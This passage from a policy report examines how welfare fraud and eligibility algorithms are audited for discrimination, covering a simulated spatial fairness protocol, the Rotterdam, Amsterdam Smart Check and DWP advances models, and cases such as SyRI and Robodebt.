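This choice has a large effect. In simulations where the auditor had perfect information about residents, an audit with a 2 × 2 grid wrongly flagged 10.4% of fair systems and detected 55.0% of unfair ones. A 3 × 3 grid reduced these rates to 4.4% and 46.6%. With a 5 × 5 grid, the audit detected only 14.6% of unfair systems, because a surface that flexible can absorb the discrimination too. Somebody has to judge which differences are legitimate, because more data cannot settle that question.

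The spatial models estimate what share of residents at each location belongs to the protected group, and how location affects income and the other features. The auditor fits these models without the decision outcomes, so that the outcomes can't influence who gets compared with whom.

**Compute the disparity.** The measure, which Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) introduced in *B-Fair*, compares pairs of similar people:

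disparity = sum of (*w* × difference in protected share × *Δ*) ÷ sum of *w*

Here *w* is higher the more alike the two people are. *Δ* is 1 if only the person in the area with the higher protected share got the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an audit has three pairs with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4. In the most similar pair, the person refused lives where 70% of residents belong to the protected group, and the person accepted lives where 20% do. In each of the other two pairs, both people got the same outcome. The disparity is (1 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.25, where 0.5 is the difference in protected share and 2 is the sum of the weights. The auditor repeats the calculation for 1,000 plausible versions of the estimated maps and uses a value near the bottom of the range of results, so that uncertain estimates do not easily lead to an accusation.

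Even a fair system has a disparity score above zero, because some people in areas where a high share of residents belong to a protected group will get worse outcomes than their peers by chance. To calibrate the test, the auditor simulates 499 sets of fair decisions for the same residents and calculates the disparity in each. The protocol flags the system if comparing its disparity with the simulated ones gives a p-value of 5% or below.

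The auditor publishes the verdict and both declarations. The auditor also reports the disparity with its uncertainty, the range of disparities a fair system would produce in that city, and the verdicts reached with slightly coarser and finer surfaces.

Two of the simulated cities show why the cutoff has to be calibrated locally. The borrowed cutoff comes from other simulated cities, where fair outcomes did not cluster.

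| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average for a fair system in this city | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own cutoff | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Borrowed cutoff | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| Verdict with borrowed cutoff | Flagged | Cleared |
| Verdict with own cutoff | Cleared | Flagged |

The borrowed cutoff gives the wrong result for both cities. No single cutoff could be right for both, because the fair city has the higher disparity.

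### How often the protocol is right

Jafta and colleagues simulated hundreds of cities with 800 residents each. Outcomes clustered for legitimate reasons in every city, and in some the system also discriminated. They tested auditors who knew the true distribution of the protected group and the features that mattered, and auditors who had to estimate these from records, as real auditors would.

| Audit | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems flagged |
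|---|---|---|
| True values known, legitimate clustering ignored | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| True values known, borrowed cutoff | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values known, local calibration | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Values estimated, borrowed cutoff | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Values estimated, local calibration | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Local calibration brought the rate of false alarms close to the intended 5%. For a realistic audit, it also lowered the detection rate from 27.4% to 22.4%, which seems reasonable given that it removed nearly two-thirds of the false alarms.

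More data did not make the borrowed cutoff reliable. In cities of 1,600 people, auditors who used it still wrongly flagged 17.8% of fair systems, even though they knew the true values. A city's legitimate clusters may happen to overlap the areas where the protected group lives, and counting more of its residents does not change that.

The protocol can also raise more false alarms in larger audits. With the 3 × 3 surface, the false alarm rate rose from 5.0% with 400 people to 10.2% with 1,600, because the surface only approximates the true pattern and a larger sample makes the mismatch easier to detect. The simulations stopped at 1,600 people, but a national benefits agency may make hundreds of thousands of decisions, so it would need new simulations before relying on the 3.4% figure.

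The measure is also narrower than a scan. It counts only disadvantage that follows where the protected group lives, so it would miss a badly treated district with an average ethnic mix. It also doesn't count unequal treatment of two ethnic groups living in the same street.

### What a clean result is worth

An audit's statistical power is the chance that it detects unfairness when it exists. The realistic version of the protocol had a power of 22.4%, so it missed more than three-quarters of the unfair systems. The simulated discrimination was substantial. The odds of a bad outcome for comparable people were about 3.5 times as high in an area where everyone belonged to the protected group as in an area where nobody did.

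Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is unfair. The protocol clears 77.6% of unfair systems and 96.6% of fair ones, so after a clean result the chance that the system is unfair is

0.776 ÷ (0.776 + 0.966) = 45%

The audit has barely changed what the regulator should believe. If the protocol flags the system, the chance rises to 0.224 ÷ (0.224 + 0.034), or 87%, compared with only 75% under the borrowed cutoff. Jafta and colleagues say that auditors should report a failure to find unfairness as weak evidence of fairness. An agency that announced its system had "passed" such an audit would be misleading the public.

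An auditor can estimate the power of a search before relying on it by planting a cluster in the agency's records. For the city in the earlier example, the auditor could pick a random group of 400 neighbouring decisions, raise their rate of wrongful flags to 18%, run the scan and note whether it finds the zone. Repeating this a few hundred times in different places shows how often the scan would catch harm of that size. The auditor could then report, for example, that the scan found no cluster but would have missed one like this 40% of the time. If the power is too low, the agency can add years of data or test fewer places, chosen in advance.

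### Tests on real services

None of these studies audited a public service in use. The mortgage scan used real decisions made by a private bank. The six-step protocol has been tested only on simulated cities, although the *B-Fair* paper illustrates the underlying measure with data published by the news organisation ProPublica. Among related methods, the clustering of Dutch student grant records came closest to auditing a public service in use, but the education agency had already stopped using that rule.

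Simulations are useful because researchers can count an audit's mistakes only if they know which systems are unfair. But the simulated residents were spread evenly over a square, whereas real cities have rivers, housing estates and empty land. Nobody yet knows how much the error rates would differ in a real city.

The scan statistic is the easiest of these methods for an agency to adopt because it needs only the place and outcome of each decision. The protocol also needs individual data on protected characteristics, a list of legitimate features and someone with the authority to decide what a fair map looks like. An agency like DUO, which does not record origin, could run a scan straight away but would need a statistics office's help to use the protocol.

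## Testing before launch and monitoring in use: welfare fraud models in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Britain

An agency that runs a fraud model can test it more thoroughly than any outsider, because it can check any case, including those the model rates as low risk. It can do this before launch and again while the model is in use. Rotterdam had written code for a basic test but did not run it.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam ranked its approximately 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model built with the consultancy Accenture's help. Each year it investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators went through other people's laundry. The model's code included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the top 10% of scores. Lighthouse Reports'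 *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* found no mention of the script in the city's handbook, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam also said it had withdrawn the model after internal assessments found bias that it could not remove, so it must have tested the model in some other way.

### What the Rotterdam model reacted to

The reporters obtained the model and ran it on its own training data in two ways. They first compared the scores of existing groups, such as parents and everyone else, to see who got high scores. Then they made copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, to see which characteristics raised scores. For example, everyone was a woman in one copy and a man in another.

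A group can be overrepresented among the highest scorers even if the trait that defines it has little direct effect on the score. Parents were 1.7 times as common among the highest scorers as in the whole dataset. When the reporters changed only parenthood, the ratio for people with one child was 1.09, so most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to share, such as a past relationship. When they changed only sex, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men. Changing everyone's command of Dutch from good to poor more than doubled the number of flags. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin.

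Together, these effects made the model more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics. Some of the invented people were unrealistic, such as a person over 60 with a small child, but tests on a second, synthetic dataset gave mostly similar results.

Age affected the score more than any other factor, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880.

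The reconstruction could not show whether the model made more mistakes about women or migrants, because Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations. If fraud really was more common in one group, higher scores for that group might have been accurate. Rotterdam could have measured the model's real error rates for each group by comparing its scores with the results of investigations into randomly chosen recipients. About 21% of those recipients had broken a rule, compared with around half of the people in the training data.

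The random checks also show how weak the model was. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If that means its hit rate was 50% higher, only about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule.

### Smart Check and its shadow test

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations into welfare applications found nothing wrong, and in 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to better select which applications to investigate. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

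Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. An application scoring above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who decided whether it needed a full investigation. A second officer then investigated, and a third employee made the final decision.

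The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect a group, the model would learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

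Amsterdam then ran a shadow test, a trial of a model on real cases that has no consequences for the people involved. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined those it had flagged. For unflagged applications, the city relied on the caseworkers' view that nothing needed investigating. Any problem that both the model and the caseworkers missed therefore counted as a correct clearance.

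The first version of the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by one measure and to Dutch applicants by another. It flagged 43.9% of innocent non-Dutch applicants, compared with 25.9% of innocent Dutch ones, but 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

The city also measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

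### Why the measures conflict

No adjustment could have made Smart Check fair by every measure. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 600 applications from A and 400 from B have real problems. The table shows two ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates as A | Group B, same flags as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 360 | 240 | 360 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 180 | 120 |
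| Flag rate | 48% | 42% | 48% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 43% | 25% |
| False positive share | 12% | 18% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Real problems caught | 60% | 60% | 90% |

In the middle column, innocent people in both groups have the same 30% chance of a wrongful flag, but a flag in group B is much more likely to be wrong. In the last column, flags are equally reliable in both groups, but innocent people in group A are more likely to get one. The conflict follows from the definitions:

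false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

If the base rates differ between groups, the false positive share and the false positive rate can both be equal across groups only if the model never wrongly flags anyone.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. If Amsterdam had cut the share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7% while catching just as many real problems, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for innocent Dutch ones. The gap in false discovery rates would have almost doubled, from 6 to 12 percentage points.

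A more accurate model can narrow every gap between groups, which contradicts Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. If a model caught 95% of real problems and wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people in both invented groups, the false discovery rates would be 0.7% and 1.6%. Measures of bias conflict most when a model is inaccurate, as Smart Check was.

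The size of the conflict also depends on the labels. Smart Check's base rates, 60% for non-Dutch and 47% for Dutch applicants, come from investigators' judgments. If investigators were stricter with non-Dutch applicants, the true base rates may have been closer together.

### Reweighting, and a pilot that went the other way

To correct the bias by nationality, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for applications with nothing wrong. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants were labelled worth investigating. Counting each of those Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of the non-Western cases as 0.83 brings both totals to about 50, so the model is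 less likely to associate non-Western nationality with problems.

On the test data, the first version had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and reweighting removed nearly all of that gap. But men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

The city then ran a live pilot, which Lighthouse Reports says lasted from June to August 2023. The Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now had consequences.

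The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city had wanted fewer investigations but got more, and the share that found a problem was barely higher than the caseworkers'. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. The register entry now lists the model as out of use but still includes the claims, made before the pilot, that the model was fairer and more accurate than staff.

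The cutoff of 0.56 probably explains most of the extra investigations. About half of the training cases had the label, so a score of 0.56 meant roughly a 56% chance of a problem among cases like those. If only 7% of new applications have one, the same score means a much smaller chance:

odds in use = (0.56 ÷ 0.44) × (0.07 ÷ 0.93) = 0.096, or a chance of about 9%

The city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.93 to flag only applications with at least an even chance of a problem, assuming that the model's scores were accurate for the training cases and that only the base rate had changed. The first version's test results did little to reveal this problem, because about half of the test cases had the label too.

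The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city had not adjusted the model for sex. The mix of applicants may have changed since 2021–22. The city could check this by comparing the 15 features in the two periods, but the published results don't include such a comparison.

Small numbers could account for some of the gap. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a ratio of 1.22 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.98 to 1.52. The true gap could then be zero, or more than twice the observed gap. Chance would be a less likely explanation if the model wrongly flagged well over 18% of men.

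The city also seems to have had no way to tell how caseworkers would have handled the pilot's applications, because Smart Check completely replaced their screening, according to Lighthouse Reports. But the Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If the city kept those reviews, they would be the best evidence on whether the model or the applicants had changed.

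### What people concluded from Amsterdam

Critics had objected before the first test. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the project. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or those in certain postcodes, worse off. He thought the city should instead look for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

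Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, made the fair criticism that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

As the defenders argue, a model should be compared with the process it replaces, not with perfection, but Smart Check failed that comparison too because it led to more investigations without a better hit rate. The city was right to stop on that evidence, even though the pilot was too small to establish how biased the model was. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The shadow test could have exposed the main problem more cheaply if the city had run it on ordinary incoming applications and repeated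 it after reweighting.

### Britain's Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept using a fraud model despite finding large disparities. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover the wait for their first payment. Since 2021 a machine-learning model has scored these requests and sent the riskiest to an employee to approve or refuse. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion.

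DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for that year, measures how often the model flagged requests from each group and how often those flags were correct. DWP counted a flag as correct if an employee refused the advance. For each measure, it divided each group's rate by the largest group's rate, and called the ratio "notable" if it was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Group | Compared with | How often flagged | How often the flag was right |
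|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

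The model flagged people aged 55–65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35–44, and was right about them much less often. This is more worrying than the striking figure for people aged 66 or over, who made only 0.1% of the requests.

DWP did not report the false positive share, the measure Amsterdam chose, but it can be estimated from DWP's figures. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were correct about as often for both groups, so it must have wrongly flagged non-UK nationals about 2.3 times as often. For people aged 55–65, the ratio must be above 2.8. The model would have failed Amsterdam's test by a wide margin.

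DWP's way of reading its two measures is also questionable. It considers a result good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, regardless of their size. Couples passed because the model flagged them slightly less often and was right less often when it did. But a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person, one of the largest disparities in the assessment. This suggests that the model flagged far too many couples.

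### Groups DWP could not test, and why it continued

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP tested. It asks claimants about others, such as ethnicity, in an optional questionnaire, but uses the answers only if at least 70% of the flagged group responded, and too few did. DWP also treated nationality as unprotected, although the Equality Act defines race to include it. DWP could ask a statistics office to link its records, as the Dutch student grant agency did, so Amnesty International goes too far in arguing that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

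DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to go on using the model while retraining it. It gave several reasons:

- An employee makes every decision, without seeing the score or knowing that the model selected the request. DWP mixes in some low-risk requests so that employees do not assume every case is suspicious.
- When an employee approves a flagged request, the median delay is one day.
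- The model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random control group.
- The alternative would be to check everyone, which would inconvenience far more people.

The first of these is a real safeguard, and better than many agencies have. But it cannot make the flags fair, and when an employee wrongly refuses someone an advance, DWP counts the flag as correct. The median delay is reassuring for the typical applicant, but it doesn't show how long the tenth with the longest delays waited, or whether they came mostly from one group. A delay of a few days matters to someone who has asked for an advance because they have no money.

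DWP's description of the control group leaves the 2.9 figure unclear. DWP says the group combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, fraud could be at most about twice as common among flagged requests as in the control group, because half of the control group would also be flagged requests. A ratio of 2.9 makes sense only if DWP sampled the same fraction of low-risk and high-risk requests, or weighted the results. If DWP published the number of cases checked and refused in each category, outsiders could resolve this and estimate how much fraud the model misses.

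The model saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from DWP's most senior official. DWP's other controls prevented much more fraud. Trendall could not get DWP to confirm whether the model had saved more than it cost. Such small and uncertain savings weaken the argument that the model's benefits justify its disparities.

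### What has happened since

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, commits the department to retraining the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities, but sets no threshold for either. DWP withheld many other details, saying fraudsters could use them.

Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment". In July, DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published in September.

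The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain after Brexit, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. On 6 August 2026 it announced that it would take no further action (IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026)). Classified information from DWP had satisfied it that the model did not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. The model still flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. DWP's published figures put all non-UK nationals together, so they cannot show how the Europeans the IMA protects fared.

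In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected group. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The advances model may fall outside that wording because it sends requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. An MP who wants the figures should therefore ask about any check that a model triggers.

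Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. In these reviews, DWP checks whether a claimant is getting too much or too little, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP's own analyses found disparities in several earlier pilot tools, so the new model needs careful testing.

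That test should cover more than the advances assessment did. A review can affect money that someone already lives on, so DWP should measure how many people with correct payments it reviews in each group. It should also measure whom the model misses. If the model is designed to find only overpayments, it won't help people whom DWP underpays.

### A control sample large enough for a small group

A random control sample is the most important part of a monitoring system, because without one the agency cannot work out each group's false positive rate. Staff should check all cases in the same way, without knowing which ones the model would have flagged.

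The sample has to include enough people from small groups. Suppose 50,000 people claim a benefit and 4% of them, or 2,000, belong to a particular group. The agency wants an 80% chance of noticing if the model wrongly flags 20% of innocent people in that group and 10% of everyone else. The number of innocent people it needs from each side is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

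= 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. If a fifth of the people checked have broken a rule, as in Rotterdam's random checks, the agency has to check 245 people from each group, or 490 in all. If it picked people by ordinary lottery, it would need about 4,000 checks to include enough people from the small group.

Because the smaller sample deliberately over-represents the group, the agency must weight the results when it calculates an overall rate. Each person checked from the small group stands for about eight claimants, and each of the others for about 196. Without weights, the overall false positive rate would come out at 15% instead of 10.4%.

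This works for characteristics the agency records, such as age or district. For others, the agency can draw a simple random sample and have a statistics office link the results to its own data on those characteristics, or draw more cases from areas where the group is common. Since most people in a control sample have done nothing wrong, staff should begin with the least intrusive check that will answer the question, and keep payments going during it.

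### Deciding in advance when to act

DWP used a range of 0.80 to 1.25 to decide which disparities to call notable, but did not tie that range to any required action. An agency should decide what it will do at each level of disparity before it sees any results. The levels below are examples, and an agency should use simulations to set its own, because a threshold that works in one city can fail in another.

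| Measure | Investigate the cause | Pause the system |
|---|---|---|
| A group's false positive rate, divided by everyone else's | Above 1.25 | Above 1.5 in two rounds running |
| Wrongful flags in a small area | Twice the overall rate | Twice the overall rate in two rounds running |
| Eligible people who wait over a week for money | 2% of any group | 5% of any group |
| Hit rate, compared with the control sample | Less than twice as high | No higher |

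The second row is a tail measure, like those power companies use to find customers with the worst service. It needs a second round because rates in small areas vary widely by chance. Suppose a city has 100 areas with 500 innocent claimants each, and every claimant has a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged. In about one round in four, at least one area will reach twice the overall rate by luck. The chance that the same area will do so in two consecutive rounds is about one in 1,000.

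The agency also needs a rule for uncertain results. In the Amsterdam example, a ratio of 1.22 falls within DWP's range and would pass, although the true ratio could be as high as 1.52. It would be safer to clear a system only when the whole margin of error is below the level that triggers a pause, and otherwise to collect more cases.

Every retraining creates a new model, so the agency should repeat all the tests, not just the one that prompted the change. In Amsterdam, reweighting improved the results by nationality but worsened them for parents. Before switching, the agency can shadow-test the new version by running it and the old one on the same control cases. Some of those cases must stay out of the training data, or the new version will look better than it is. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so it should have repeated the tests every year.

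Finally, a named person needs the authority to stop the system without first proving that it broke the law. Groot Wassink had that authority in Amsterdam and used it within months of the pilot. DWP's transparency record names the head of its Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the official responsible for the advances model, but that unit also runs the model. Someone who doesn't have to deliver the savings would be better placed to judge whether to stop it. That person also needs a plan for how staff will choose cases once the system is off. Choosing them at random, as the Dutch education minister ordered for student grants, avoids returning to untested human selection.

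## When outsiders find the harm: complaints, courts and records requests

An agency that does not run these tests can report good figures for years, because it rarely learns of mistakes that nobody challenges. Suppose it accuses 10,000 people of fraud, and 3,000 of them are innocent. If 5% of those 3,000 appeal and all win, the agency records 150 mistakes, an error rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 30%, and counts the money it takes from the other 2,850 as savings.

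People have many reasons not to appeal. Amnesty International found that when Dutch parents accused of childcare benefit fraud asked what they had got wrong, officials often gave no answer. In Denmark, Amnesty's researchers had trouble finding benefit claimants who would talk about fraud investigations, because many feared reprisals. The researchers describe this in *How We Did It*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Others may assume that the agency is right, or pay a small debt to avoid the trouble.

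Even a successful appeal usually corrects one decision but leaves the rule behind it in place. The agency can repay the person who appealed and keep applying the rule to everyone else.

### Reading complaints as data

Complaints have the same weakness as crime reports, because their number depends both on how often people are harmed and on how readily they complain:

reversals = wrongful refusals × chance that a wrongly refused person appeals × chance that the appeal succeeds

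Suppose an appeal panel reverses 80% of the wrongful refusals it hears and none of the correct ones. The table compares two invented districts.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 300 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 50 | 30 |
| Appeals by people correctly refused | 50 | 10 |
| Refusals reversed | 40 | 24 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 40% | 60% |

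South has three times as many wrongful refusals as North, but fewer appeals and reversals. Only the success rate of appeals suggests that South has the bigger problem, and it can mislead too, because it will be high wherever advisers take on only the strongest cases. An auditor should report all these figures by area and group, then re-examine a random sample of unappealed refusals. In North, 50 of the 900 unappealed refusals were wrong (6%), compared with 270 of 960 in South (28%). A sample of 100 from each district would almost always reveal a gap that large.

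The success rate also means little if the panel cannot consider new evidence. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) describes a court case over South Africa's social relief grant, in which the claimants' lawyer said that people file about a million appeals a month and 99% of them fail. The grant's rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so an applicant ruled out by an outdated record could not send in a document to correct it. The failure rate is therefore not proof that the original decisions were accurate, though an agency might present it that way.

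The reasons for reversals are often more useful than their number. If 20 people in different towns win because of the same faulty step, everyone whose case went through that step may be affected. With a fixed rule, a single reversal can be enough to reveal a fault, just as one test case could expose an error in Spain's BOSCO program. The auditor should record the rule, the data source and the reason for each reversal, then check how many other decisions relied on the same rule or data.

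Legal aid offices are a good place to spot repeated problems, because one adviser may see many clients with the same letter. An auditor can divide each office's cases by the number of claimants it serves, but a high rate may reflect one energetic lawyer, and a low one may mean that nobody nearby offers advice. The auditor can remove constant differences between offices by comparing each office with its own figures from before the system began. If cases rise from five to 40 a quarter at one office and barely change at the others, the auditor has a reason to investigate that office's cases. The survey of lawyers in the Dutch student grant case gave a similar lead, though it could not measure the bias.

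### Four cases and how long they took

| | Start | Early warning | Official recognition | People affected | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model) | 2017, National Ombudsman | 2020 | Tens of thousands of parents | Lawyers, journalists and the Ombudsman, then official inquiries |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014 (legal basis) | Before 2010, about an earlier project | February 2020 | Residents of targeted districts | A lawsuit by civil society groups |
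| Robodebt, Australia | July 2015 | 2014, government lawyers | 2019–2020 | More than 400,000 | A legal aid test case and a class action |
| Relief grant, South Africa | May 2020 | October 2021, university researchers | January 2025, under appeal | About 4.5 million wrongly refused, by a 2021 estimate | A lawsuit by campaigners and a think tank |

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, and the model gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch citizenship. The authority suspended payments to the parents it selected and investigated them. Officials using the model could not see which inputs had produced a score. The authority could demand immediate payment of large sums over a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage.

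Parents, whistle-blowers, lawyers, politicians and journalists warned about the harm. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families, and the scandal became widely known the following year. The data protection authority reported on the use of nationality in July 2020. A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

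Complaints exposed the harsh treatment first, because parents could see the letters and the debts. Parents had no way to tell that nationality had raised their scores, and it took an investigation with access to the authority's records to establish how the authority had used it. The figure of tens of thousands covers the whole scandal, including harsh recovery rules unrelated to the model, so it is not a count of the families the authority wrongly accused because of their nationality.

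### SyRI: a ruling without error rates

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch agencies pool their records to search for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) traces the technique to earlier projects, including one from 2005 that compared welfare recipients' water use with their declared living arrangements in 65 municipalities. The data protection authority criticised that project, but the government kept linking records in other forms and gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014.

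In a SyRI project, agencies supplied records on matters such as work, housing, tax and benefits. A processor replaced names with codes and linked the files. A risk model then gave points for suspicious facts, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly. Government analysts examined the cases that scored above a cut-off and decided which to report for investigation, and nobody told the people concerned.

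The government admitted in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Between 2008 and 2014, 19 of 21 completed projects that used SyRI or its forerunners targeted particular neighbourhoods. Opponents argued that this targeting would create a feedback loop and confirm the districts' bad reputation.

Several civil society groups and two writers sued the government over SyRI in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They could not measure SyRI's errors because the government kept the risk model secret. The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion, and it did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked. It also did not consider targeting problem districts unlawful in every case.

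The court found that SyRI could link people to fraud because of poverty or an immigration background, and that outsiders could not check whether the safeguards prevented this. People also had no realistic way to defend themselves against a report based on secret indicators. No independent body reviewed each project beforehand to decide whether it needed so much personal data. The court therefore ruled that the law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

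The claimants won without proving that SyRI treated any group worse, so the ruling is useful to people who cannot get an agency's data. But it does not show how many people SyRI wrongly flagged or where they lived.

### Robodebt: when a yearly average invents a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often spread the yearly figure evenly across the year.

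Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A student has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly claims $500 each time, then works for 13 fortnights at $1,600 and claims nothing. The student's average income is $800 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $200. Averaging therefore produces a debt of $300 for each of the 13 claims, or $3,900 in total, although the student owes nothing. Averaging would give the right result for someone who earned $800 every fortnight.

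The false debts therefore fell on people with irregular earnings, such as casual and seasonal workers. Comparing people with steady and irregular earnings would have revealed this group, but a map of districts might not have.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. In 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that Robodebt debts were not legally enforceable. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews of welfare decisions, later admitted she had never read that ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

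The tribunal went on to reject averaging in many more cases, but it did not publish its first-level decisions. If the government had appealed to the second level, the cases would have become public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the government let the decisions stand and carried on with the scheme. Each person who won got relief, but other people with similar debts had no easy way to learn that the tribunal kept rejecting the method.

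In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for its client Deanna Amato. The next year the government settled a class action and cancelled all debts based on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

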